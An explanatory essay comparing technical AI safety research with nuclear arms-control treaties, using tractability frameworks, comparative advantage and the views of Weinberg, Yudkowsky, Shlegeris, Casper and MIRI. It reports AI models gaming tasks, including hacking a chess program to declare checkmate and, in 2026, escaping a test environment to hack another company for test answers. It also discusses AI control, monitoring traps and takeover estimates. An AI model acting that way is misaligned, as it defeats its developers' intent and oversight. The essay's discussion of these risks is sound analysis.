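# Technical AI safety research or treaties on existential threats: which is more tractable, and who should do it

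## What is being compared, and how to judge it

An existential threat is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most lists of such threats include both advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. Much of the effort to reduce the risk from AI goes into research on making the systems behave as intended, while most of the hope for reducing nuclear risk has rested on treaties between governments. Some people argue that a technically trained person who wants to lower existential risk should do AI safety research, because it needs the consent of few people, while disarmament needs governments to agree.

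The advice treats two questions as one. The first is which kind of work lowers existential risk more per unit of effort, and the second is which kind a technically trained person should do. The answers can differ, because a gifted engineer with no patience for committees may be better suited to research even if an average year of treaty work does more good than an average year of research. A few engineers may also be worth having in foreign ministries if their skills are scarce there, even if research does more good on average.

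The advice compares technical work on AI with political work on nuclear weapons, so both the threat and the kind of work differ. But each threat involves both kinds of work. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists treaties, auditing standards, liability law and the regulation of computing resources alongside technical research as ways to keep humans in control of AI. Engineers also help carry out nuclear agreements every day. Someone who finds treaties hopelessly slow therefore has a reason to avoid treaty work on either threat, but not a reason to choose AI over nuclear weapons.

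### The two kinds of work

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which researchers asked some AI models to win a game of chess, and the models hacked the chess program so that it declared instant checkmate, which met the literal request but not its intent. In a more serious case in 2026, models under internal evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their closed test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Safety researchers design tests that reveal such behaviour, work out what in the training produced it, and change the training or add a safeguard.

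Such things happen because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system on huge amounts of text and then reward or penalise what it produces, and the result can have aims that nobody chose. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Some researchers work on it through training. They reward the answers that people rate highly, or have the model revise its own answers to follow written principles. Other researchers study a model's internal workings, or test what it can do and tends to do. Still others prepare for the possibility that alignment may fail, using monitors, closed computing environments and traps such as fake passwords that set off an alarm when a model accesses them.

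The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival. The tax can also be negative, when alignment training makes a model better at its tasks.

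The idea of an alignment tax came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, and the researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. Christiano also distinguished two approaches to the tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by finding or favouring methods that are easier to align. This distinction bears on the choice between research and treaties because persuasion and coordination are political work, while methods that are easier to align come from laboratories.

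Arms control consists of agreements between states that limit the testing, building, holding or use of weapons. Disarmament is the part that reduces or abolishes a class of weapons, and non-proliferation is the part that keeps weapons from spreading to more states. In *The Foundations of Arms Control*, Daase and Kuhn give three goals that most scholars would recognise, and abolition is not among them: making war less likely, limiting the violence if war comes, and cutting the political and economic costs of being prepared for it. A hotline between two capitals removes no weapons but may still prevent a war, so judging arms control only by the number of warheads scrapped underestimates what it does.

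Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are an ordinary example of arms control at work. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) describes an inspector who leaves the hotel at six in the morning, drives three hours to a power plant and goes through the records of fuel bought, stored and used. After a radiation scan and a change into protective clothing, the inspector checks the seals on the reactor and the surveillance cameras. The inspector then looks through a special viewer into a pool 16 metres deep for the blue glow that spent fuel gives off, to make sure that the operator has as much fuel as the records show. The agency has recruited mostly physicists, chemists and engineers for this work. It also employs people who support the inspectors, such as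 Chris Martinez, an engineer whose projects include a glass seal for them to use.

The inspector's day is an example of verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. States also verify from a distance, with satellite images and radiation sensors. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the purpose as monitoring what the parties do to determine whether they are complying. Instruments can do much of the monitoring, but governments still have to decide in advance how much intrusion they will accept, and afterwards what to do about a suspicious reading. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that any successful system takes both technical and diplomatic expertise. They wrote at a low point for the field, after the last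 arms control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired with nothing to replace it.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

For the question of impact, many people who compare global problems use a formula with three factors. Holden Karnofsky, who was then choosing causes for charitable funding, devised an informal version around 2013, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form the next year. EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out the factors as ratios (it calls scale "importance"):

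- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel:

Scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra person

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point solved is worth 10 units. Suppose 1,000 people already work on it, so one more raises the effort by 0.1%. And suppose doubling the effort would solve a tenth of the problem, which comes to 0.1% of the problem for each 1% of extra effort. The newcomer then does 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 units of good. If doubling the effort would solve only a hundredth of the problem, the newcomer does 0.01 units of good, even though the size of the problem and the number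 of people working on it are the same.

The argument about consent is about tractability. Someone who argues that research needs few people's agreement is predicting that an extra year of research would achieve more than an extra year of diplomacy. Scale is also disputed, including whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. Neglectedness depends on whom one counts, but a researcher can at least begin to count people and money. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes tractability as typically the hardest factor to score, because it requires predicting the future rather than measuring what already exists. Its scoring table runs from problems where doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem to those where it would solve all of it, a ten-thousandfold range.

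Past results would help, but they are hard to apply to new work. 80,000 Hours lists political advocacy and original research, the two kinds of work compared here, among the fields where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely difficult, because an advocate's circumstances keep changing and nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, most respondents judged alignment harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Some people think it is virtually impossible to reduce the risk without stopping AI development, while many experts see promising approaches.

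*Against neglectedness* points out that the formula leaves tractability undefined for a problem nobody has worked on, since any first effort is an infinite percentage increase. This doesn't matter here, because people have worked in both fields for decades. The essay also objects that the middle terms cancel, so only the good done per extra person matters. That is true, but people find that quantity nearly impossible to estimate directly, and estimating each term separately gives them somewhere to start.

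A more serious difficulty is where to draw the boundaries of each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as "combating malaria" looks better than "global health". Comparing "technical AI safety research" with "nuclear disarmament" invites this mistake, because the first is an activity and the second is a goal. Designing a better seal for inspectors is much more tractable than making superhuman AI safe, but it solves far less. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* adds that only a small part of an enormous problem may be workable at present, and that the problem's full scale should not be counted in that case. A fair comparison has to be between two goals, or between the same amount of work on each problem, such as a year.

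Both kinds of work can also have all-or-nothing results. A draft treaty that no government signs may achieve nothing, and so may an alignment method that fails at the critical moment. 80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain solution to 10% of it. A project that will probably fail can therefore compete with one that makes steady progress, provided that someone can credibly estimate its chance of success.

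### Who should do what

Even if everyone agreed on which work has more impact, the career question would still be open, because people differ in what they can do and in what they would give up to do it. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other valuable work to do it than anyone else would. A reader's comment on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* quotes a textbook example from the economist Greg Mankiw. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, and the girl next door needs four. But James could earn $30,000 from a commercial in those two hours, while she could earn $50 in her four, so she should mow the lawn even though she is slower.

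Suppose an engineer can do 10 units of AI safety research or 4 units of policy work in a year, and a lawyer can do 1 unit of research or 3 of policy. The engineer is better at both, but gives up 2.5 units of research for each unit of policy work, while the lawyer gives up only a third of a unit. The lawyer therefore has the comparative advantage in policy. Which work each should do also depends on *v*, the value of one policy unit measured in research units. The engineer should stay in research if 10 is greater than 4*v*, which is true when *v* is below 2.5. The lawyer should choose policy if 3*v* is greater than 1, which is true when *v* is above one third.

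| Worth of a policy unit (*v*) | Engineer: research or policy | Lawyer: research or policy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 or 0.8 | 1 or 0.6 | Both do research |
| 2 | 10 or 8 | 1 or 6 | Engineer does research, lawyer does policy |
| 3 | 10 or 12 | 1 or 9 | Both do policy |

At *v* = 2, a unit of policy is worth twice a unit of research, but the engineer should still do research. At *v* = 3, the engineer should move to policy, despite being far more productive at research. The choice therefore depends on both the engineer's skill and *v*, which comes from the impact question.

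The value of *v* also changes. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains that comparative advantage matters when each additional worker in a role adds less than the one before, or when two roles depend on each other. Suppose a second policy worker would add nothing. If the lawyer takes the policy post and the engineer does research, they produce 10 + 3*v*; if they swap, they produce 1 + 4*v*. The engineer should now take the post only if *v* is above 9. But if the lawyer does not intend to go into policy, the threshold falls back to 2.5. The right choice for one person therefore depends on what others will do, which few applicants know. Research and policy can also raise each other's value. For example, a method for inspecting AI chips is of little use without an agreement that allows inspections, and it may be impossible to reach that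 agreement without the method.

Most of the disagreement is between three views. The first is that a technical person does the most good in AI safety research, because a small team can devise a method and a few companies can adopt it without anyone having to persuade governments or the public. This is similar to what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called a technological fix. The second is that treaties and other rules are worth the effort, because safety methods do not control who builds dangerous systems. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* also contends that rules can sometimes address problems that have no technical remedy. The third is that technical people should work in arms control, because governments are reluctant to sign agreements they cannot verify, and scientists and engineers are needed to make verification possible.

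## The case for technical research: few people have to be persuaded

### Weinberg's technological fix

The argument that research needs few people's consent is older than AI safety. In 1966 the United States government was turning its scientific resources to problems such as poverty and decaying cities. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, asked how many of these problems engineers could solve.

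Weinberg (1966) argued in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that the great technical projects of the previous 25 years had been comparatively simple, partly because their organisers had to convince only a few people. Once President Roosevelt decided to pursue atomic energy, it was fairly easy to mobilise the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Each scientist had to decide whether to join only once, not before every experiment. It was also easy to tell whether a project had worked, because a rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the launching pad. Even when a project failed, the result was clear, as when the government learned, after spending about a billion dollars, that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth pursuing.

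Social problems lack both advantages. Weinberg argued that they exist because many people behave in ways that harm society. Solving one means persuading many people to behave differently, often by giving up something now for a benefit that seems remote. Nobody can say exactly when a social problem is solved, either, such as when a city has been renewed enough or its air is clean enough.

A technological fix is an invention that eases a social problem without many people having to change their behaviour. For example, a dry city can get more water by taking the salt out of seawater, without residents having to stop watering their lawns. Some fixes still need persuasion, but less of it. A woman has to agree only once to an intrauterine device (IUD), whereas she has to stay motivated every day to take the contraceptive pill.

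Weinberg's boldest example was war. He observed that moral appeals had never worked very well, but that the hydrogen bomb gave leaders a selfish reason for restraint, because anyone who ordered an attack had perhaps an even chance of dying as a result. He called the bomb the nearest thing to a quick technological fix for war, but admitted that the claim was presumptuous.

This example is flawed because the bomb prevents war only through deterrence, which governments have to maintain. Each side must believe that the other could strike back after an attack, read the other's intentions correctly, and keep control of its own forces. In Weinberg's terms, deterrence is more like the pill than the IUD, because leaders have to choose restraint again in every crisis. Deterrence also has no clear test of success, since a test explosion shows that a bomb works but not that it will prevent the next war.

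Weinberg conceded much of this. He called the peace "metastable", meaning that it held but a large enough shock could end it. An aggressor still gained a great advantage by striking first, and the gap between rich and poor nations would eventually have to close if peace was to last. His remedies were mostly more technology, such as civil defence and cheap nuclear energy. But in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a version of the argument for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Weinberg (1966) also reported the critics' point that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action". He agreed with them that technology would never replace social engineering, but he thought it could make social problems less intractable and buy time.

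That conclusion supports the claim that technical research can help politics, which is weaker than the claim that it can replace politics. It is unclear whether AI safety has the advantages Weinberg described. There may well be few people to persuade, but the test of success is less clear, because a system that behaves well under examination may behave badly when it has more power or detects no sign that it is being checked.

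### Yudkowsky's three kinds of strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group to act in a certain way, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations.
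- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one defector or a small group can defeat it with catastrophic results.

Yudkowsky dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He wrote that majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but take decades, luck and the life's work of more than one person. They look easier than they are because historians write about the movements that had an impact and pass over the vast majority that came to nothing. He usually found local strategies the most plausible. Raising $100 million is hard, but he thought it vastly easier than achieving global political change. He classed speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology altogether, he thought, tended to require unanimity.

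The comparison with $100 million is uneven because the money is an input and a political change is a result. A research programme can spend $100 million and find nothing. A fairer comparison is how much research and a treaty campaign would each achieve with the same sum. The three categories also leave out agreements among a few parties. A hotline between two capitals needs only two governments, and an agreement among the handful of companies able to build the most capable AI would not require most or all of humanity to agree.

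Yudkowsky thought that which strategy can work depends on what AI turns out to be like, so people can't simply pick the most convenient one. He set out four possibilities, using "Friendly" AI to mean AI that is safe and beneficial for humanity, which is close enough to aligned AI for this purpose.

| What AI turns out to be like | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of aligned AIs can protect people from a few unaligned ones | Most developers build aligned AI (majoritarian) |
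| The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a single aligned AI, with the help of human institutions, can hold off any number of unaligned ones | One developer builds aligned AI (local and fairly easy) |
| The first AI to pass some threshold of ability can wipe out humanity if it is unaligned, or protect humanity from hostile AIs if it is aligned | The first developer to reach the threshold builds aligned AI (local but extremely hard) |
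| A single AI can destroy humanity despite the aligned ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Nobody ever builds an unaligned AI (unanimous) |

He planned for the case in which the first AI past the threshold decides the outcome, because he expected AI to improve in sudden jumps. One reason he expected jumps was that an AI might improve itself, and each improvement might make further ones possible. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements. If each leads to 1.0006 more, it can grow without limit. A tiny difference in ability could therefore separate an AI that levels off from one that far surpasses all its rivals, and a lead of a few days might be decisive.

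He also argued that planning this way made sense even if he was wrong about the jumps, because an AI designed to stay safe in extreme conditions should stay safe in milder ones. If progress turned out to be gradual, people could switch to making a majority of AIs safe, and the earlier technical work would still be useful.

So Yudkowsky's preference for local work depended on a forecast about AI as well as on the difficulty of politics. If many developers have systems of similar ability and none can stop the others, the outcome depends on what most of them do, which one careful team cannot control. Even if his forecast is right, the careful team has to get alignment right on the first try and before anyone builds AI to a lower standard. The small number of people involved is also less reassuring because, in that case, a few developers would decide for everyone, with an AI strong enough to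 overrule the rest of the world.

The chapter also argues for working on AI rather than nuclear weapons or other threats, because Yudkowsky expected aligned AI to help solve nearly any other problem, while solving another problem would still leave the danger from AI. He was less hopeful than Weinberg about technical defences in general, because attack tends to be easier than defence. People made guns centuries before bulletproof vests, and nobody yet has a shield that can stop a nuclear explosion. He has since turned to arguing for an international treaty on AI.

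### An engineer's estimate

In January 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked, told a student club at Stanford University why he had chosen his career. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (Shlegeris, 2020) presents the argument that persuaded him, which he said need not persuade anyone else. The argument has five conditions, and he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The first two concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that can do every kind of intellectual work that humans do.

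| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI would change the world enormously if it arrived in a world like the present one | 95% |
| AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years, and before anything else that would change the world as much | 60% |
| Technical work done in advance can make the arrival of AGI go better | 70% |
| Developers will use good alignment methods if they have them | 70% |
| His own research is of the right kind | 50% |

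The probability that all five are true is the product:

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

The 14% is the chance that Shlegeris's reasons for doing this work were sound. The chance that his work would prevent a catastrophe is much smaller. One reader put the chance that any particular safety researcher has a positive effect below 1%, but still thought the work worthwhile because so much is at stake. Another thought the last three conditions unnecessary, because research can also train people who will be useful later, give safety researchers credibility with developers, and show which systems are too risky to build. Shlegeris agreed that these benefits were plausible.

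The first condition depended on price. Shlegeris reasoned that a machine that could do a person's intellectual work would change very little if it cost $500,000 an hour, but would have wild effects at $10 an hour. He trusted an estimate that renting as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $6 an hour, so he did not expect AGI to stay too expensive for long.

For the second condition he started from Laplace's rule of succession, a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The rule treats each year as a draw from an urn in which the share of winning balls is unknown, and at the start it counts every share as equally likely. After *n* years without a win, the chance of at least one win in the next *m* years is:

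*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Given 60 years of AI research without AGI, this rule puts the chance of AGI at 1 in 62 for the next year and 45% for the next 50 years. Shlegeris gave the 50-year result as about 40%, but settled on an estimate of about 70% because far more talented young people were entering the field than before. A reader objected that the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, so much of its answer comes from that assumption.

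An audience member asked Shlegeris why he was not more worried about nuclear war. He replied with the same rule, citing 80 years of nuclear weapons. The rule gives nuclear war a probability of about 4% over three years, but 38% over 50 years, which is not far below the figure for AGI. It is therefore a poor reason to choose AI over nuclear weapons, and the case for AI has to rest on other evidence, such as how fast the field is growing. That evidence is much stronger now than it was in 2020. Raising the estimate for the second condition to 95% and leaving the others unchanged would give a total of 22%.

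Shlegeris chose which group to join based on his skills. He could have worked for MIRI or for Paul Christiano, who disagreed about which research would help. MIRI wanted people who were good at functional programming and type theory, two mathematical approaches to writing software. Shlegeris had those skills, but not the machine learning skills Christiano wanted. When he asked Christiano how much worse his work would be at MIRI, Christiano said four times worse. He went anyway, partly because he thought three people in the field were much smarter than he was, and two of them were at MIRI. By 2020 he had come to agree with many of Christiano's views, but he stayed at MIRI because of his comparative advantage.

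### Whether it helps to start early

Shlegeris himself raised two doubts about the third condition. The first was that problems often solve themselves. Nobody has to campaign for Mars spaceships to carry enough food, because the people who build and board them will not want to starve. The second was that thinking ahead is hard. He could not name a single case in which someone had usefully solved a technical problem 20 years before it arose. The closest was encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and he suspected that its inventors simply enjoyed the mathematics. A student added that the cryptographers at least had a definition of a quantum computer, while nobody knew what AGI would look like.

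Shlegeris's main reply was that researchers can work on an easier version of the problem. Suppose someone hands you an infinitely fast computer on a USB drive. You could run any machine-learning system on it, so using it safely should be no harder than using a real AI system safely. Yet he did not know how to use it safely even to design a drug. If researchers solve this easier problem, part of the solution may apply to real systems, and if they cannot, they will have learned that the real problem is very hard.

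He also compared alignment with computer security. An engineer who needs a flawless operating system for a satellite armed with nuclear weapons should think about security from the start, because early design choices can make it drastically easier or harder to prove the system secure. Even if research in the last few years before AGI is worth ten times as much as research today, somebody has to train the people who will do it beforehand.

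One reader was unconvinced by the comparison. He knew of no real system whose safety had required extensive abstract reasoning beforehand, and he thought security usually fails in the details. This is a good objection to research on idealised computers, but a weaker one to most current safety research, because researchers can now test their methods on capable systems, including ones that cheat at chess or break out of a test environment. They still have to predict whether a method that works on today's systems will work on much more capable ones.

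### Whether developers would use the method

The fourth condition matters most to the argument about consent, because a method that nobody adopts reduces no risk. Shlegeris bet that if aligned AI cost only 10% more to build than unaligned AI, and a person could understand the explanation in a day, developers would more likely than not use the method. He had talked to people at leading AI companies and believed them when they said they did not want to kill everyone. Jan Leike was less hopeful. He thought even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive, though his figure referred to computing power, not the cost of building the system.

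Shlegeris was much less confident about expensive methods. He imagined that an unaligned AI costs $10 billion and an aligned one $100 billion, and that both prices halve every year. A developer with a fixed budget can then afford the aligned AI only some time after the unaligned one:

delay in years = log₂(cost of aligned AI ÷ cost of unaligned AI)

A tenfold difference means a delay of 3.3 years, and a 10% difference means about seven weeks. A developer might well have a seven-week lead over its rivals. Shlegeris thought alignment was more likely to take about three extra years, and he doubted that a careful developer would have that much time.

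A student at the talk objected that almost any software company will promise good security and then fail to deliver it. Shlegeris agreed and said, "that's how we might all die". He was optimistic only about methods that are cheap and easy to explain. A reader then pointed out that companies are least willing to spend money on subtle problems, which is where outside researchers are most useful, since companies will probably fix the obvious problems anyway.

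Five years later, in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris imagined a company like the ones the student described. It talks about AI risk but, apart from ten worried employees, does not take misalignment very seriously. Those ten have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little influence, so they can only use methods that take few resources and don't make anyone else's work harder. He thought they could still reduce the risk substantially, and that researchers outside the company should develop methods for them to use.

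Several commenters found even this too hopeful. One argued that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work, and guessed that the ten would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. This commenter thought they might still manage to monitor the company's own use of its AI after the fact. Another recalled that OpenAI had promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but later withdrew the offer. A company with 1,000 researchers can easily contain ten who want to use a good method and many more who would find it a nuisance.

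Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests limiting the cost of safety by using expensive but very safe AI agents only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which he puts at under 1% of all tasks. Suppose a company's tasks would otherwise all cost the same, and for 1% of them it uses a safe agent that costs ten times as much. Its total bill rises by 9%, which is within the range of Shlegeris's bet. But the company has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, and an employee in a hurry may have a reason to overlook them.

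Shlegeris said in 2020 that if anyone with enough AI chips could build something that kills everyone, governments would eventually have to license the chips or run them themselves, much as they control plutonium. But he had little faith that politicians would understand why and how to do this, and he felt safer in a world that did not depend on complicated government action. His example of official incompetence was a $1.2 billion American programme for quantum computing, which he had learned about from the audience earlier in the talk. That is thin evidence, and he had also mentioned one success, that the government arrests people who try to make smallpox.

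Shlegeris's position has since moved towards persuasion. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, his colleague Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will they require. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% with the most political will and 75% with almost none. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, the risk depends heavily on how much other people are willing to do. He concludes that most effort should go into the cases with little political will, in which staff and leaders at AI companies matter most.

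In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris still expects that a few people using cheap methods inside companies may prevent much of the risk, but he is less keen on that plan than he was and keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety. He also sees a problem for researchers who develop methods and leave the politics to others, because a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will adopt whatever satisfies them, which may not be what reduces the most risk for the money. He therefore favours methods that outsiders can check, such as AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if alignment fails. He thinks outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment.

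Shlegeris remains doubtful about regulation. Legislators have to choose safety measures in advance, partly by what an inspector can verify, while companies lobby to change the text. He does not expect a government to set a sensible limit on the risk of AI takeover and hold companies to it, because he thinks companies will impose a risk of something like 10% or 20% a year. He argues that a government that believed such a number would take much more drastic action to coordinate with other countries, rather than negotiate over the percentage.

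## The case for treaties: safety methods do not decide who builds what

### A problem with no technical solution

Two years before Weinberg wrote about technological fixes, Wiesner and York (1964) observed in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the nuclear arms race was giving the United States and the Soviet Union more military power but less security. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser. Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later ran research and engineering at the Pentagon. Their "considered professional judgment" was that this dilemma had no technical solution, and they thought that looking for one in science and technology alone would make things worse. They wanted more arms control, followed by disarmament.

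Wiesner and York's main example was missile defence. American engineers had designed a system called Nike-Zeus to shoot down warheads one by one. Meanwhile, weapon designers came up with decoys and rockets that released several warheads at once. Nike-Zeus could not cope with these, so the United States abandoned it. They concluded that work on defences mainly encouraged people to invent ways around them. Even a perfect defence would have been dangerous if only one side had it, because the other side could no longer deter an attack.

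A formula in the article helps to explain why the attacker had the advantage. If each missile works with probability *r* and the attacker fires *N* of them at a city, the chance of destroying the city is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

Wiesner and York used the formula to argue that bigger bombs were pointless, since a small one destroys a city just as surely. The formula also applies to defence. If missiles work 80% of the time, two of them have a 96% chance of destroying the city. If the defender then builds a system that stops half of all missiles, the attacker can get back to about 95% by firing six instead of two. Buying four more missiles is much easier than inventing such a system.

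The two men were not neutral, since Wiesner was campaigning for President Johnson, whose opponent wanted new weapons systems. But they had spent their careers developing weapons and did not distrust technology in general. They accepted that hardened silos and missile submarines made a country more likely to be able to strike back after an attack. Their reasoning has held up better than their forecast that the arms race would lead steadily "downward into oblivion". More than sixty years later, there has been neither oblivion nor disarmament, though treaties may have helped prevent oblivion.

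The ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted their judgement in *The tragedy of the commons* (1968) and argued that the arms race was one of a class of problems with no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only scientific techniques and requires little or no change in people's values. These problems depend on the choices of several parties, and a new invention leaves each party with a reason to carry on as before. Desalination works for a dry city because nobody gains by making the water salty again, whereas a missile defence gives the other side a reason to build more missiles.

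AI safety is only partly a technical problem. Getting a system to do what its developer intends is largely technical, but rival companies and states decide who builds powerful systems, how fast and for what purpose. One company's safety method does not restrain a competitor that skips it to avoid the alignment tax.

### Nuclear technology does what its users want

In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper applied similar reasoning to AI. He wrote that people have practically solved the "alignment" of nuclear technology, since it produces energy when its users want energy and "reliably destroys cities when its users want". The world is still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons.

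He argued that alignment would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe only if the people in control of AI were reliably responsible and no disaster could come from the combined effects of many systems that each worked as intended. He doubted that either condition would hold. He expected AI to spread as other powerful technologies have, in which case some developers will almost certainly be reckless or malicious. Better alignment could even add to the danger, because it speeds up AI development and makes AI more useful to people who want to do harm.

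Casper gave two explanations for why the field concentrates on alignment anyway. Most people in it have technical training and look for well-defined technical problems. AI companies also benefit from the idea that the danger lies in the AI rather than in the companies, since the remedy is then for them to build and align it. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the work is useless. People can choose a problem because it suits their training and still be right that it matters. If comparative advantage counts, their training is also a good reason for many of them to keep working on alignment.

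The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness, because a warhead has no aims and will not try to escape human control, as an AI system might. One reader of Casper's essay argued that without a solution to alignment, more and more people will learn to build powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die, and will make money by running them. The same reader denied that alignment researchers think their work is sufficient, and pointed out that many of them talk about governance all the time.

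This reader compared alignment to the equipment and procedures of a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest level of biological containment. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was studying potential pandemic viruses at BSL-2, a much lower level. Inventing BSL-4 was still not a waste of time. Some people should make high containment cheap and easy to use, others should persuade laboratories to use it, and others should argue against doing the riskiest experiments at all.

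Casper answered that he had never objected to alignment methods existing, just as he was glad that nuclear weapons do not go off by accident. He complained that AI companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness deserved. But he also said that alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough. Much of the dispute depends on that judgement, and later events count against it, since the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in 2026 were not doing what their developer wanted.

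A hypothetical example shows how safety research and treaties fit together. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 40%. If a safety method cuts a developer's risk to a tenth and eight of the ten use it, that chance falls to 13%, with about three quarters of the remaining risk coming from the two that don't use it. If all ten use it, the chance falls to 5%. Without the method, an agreement among all ten could reduce the risk only by having them build less or stop.

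Another reader rejected Casper's picture of an endless struggle. He argued that if people get powerful AI and can control it, most of today's coordination problems will become solvable, because smarter and more competent people could overcome them. The critical period would then last a few decades at most, and much of the work in it would be technical. Casper worried that this view could justify a small group taking over the world. The reader replied that he neither wanted nor assumed that. But the reader's argument applies only once somebody has controllable AI, so it offers little help with the years before that, when companies and governments are deciding how much risk to take to get there first.

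Another objection to purely technical work is that it cannot settle what counts as safe. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made this case in Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. They pointed out that engineers once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and that women died in the resulting cars at much higher rates. They asked which technical expert is qualified to decide whose values an AI system should follow. This is a good reason to involve other kinds of expert, but it is not specifically a reason for treaties. Casper's priorities were also mostly domestic. He wanted more capable government agencies, more openness from companies and better preparation for disasters, all of which a country can start on without a treaty.

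### How MIRI came to put policy first

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Shlegeris worked, has become an unlikely supporter of international agreement. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI concentrated on alignment. By the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then its leader, was writing that its latest research push had "largely failed".

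MIRI (2024) said in a strategy update that it had made policy its main objective in 2023, supported by public communication. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. It planned to continue some research, but thought the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Alignment is now a fairly small part of MIRI's activities, according to its *Research* page.

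The institute had also become more hopeful about governments, because the public and policymakers took the risk more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. The chief executives of several AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was, and senators took notes.

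These signs of attention are still far from a treaty. MIRI itself called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

The change is less of a reversal than it seems. In 2008 Yudkowsky had already allowed for a case in which only a unanimous strategy would work. He did not have to become optimistic about politics to change his position. Once he stopped believing that any team could build an aligned AI in time, the only way left to avoid the catastrophe was for nobody to build the technology.

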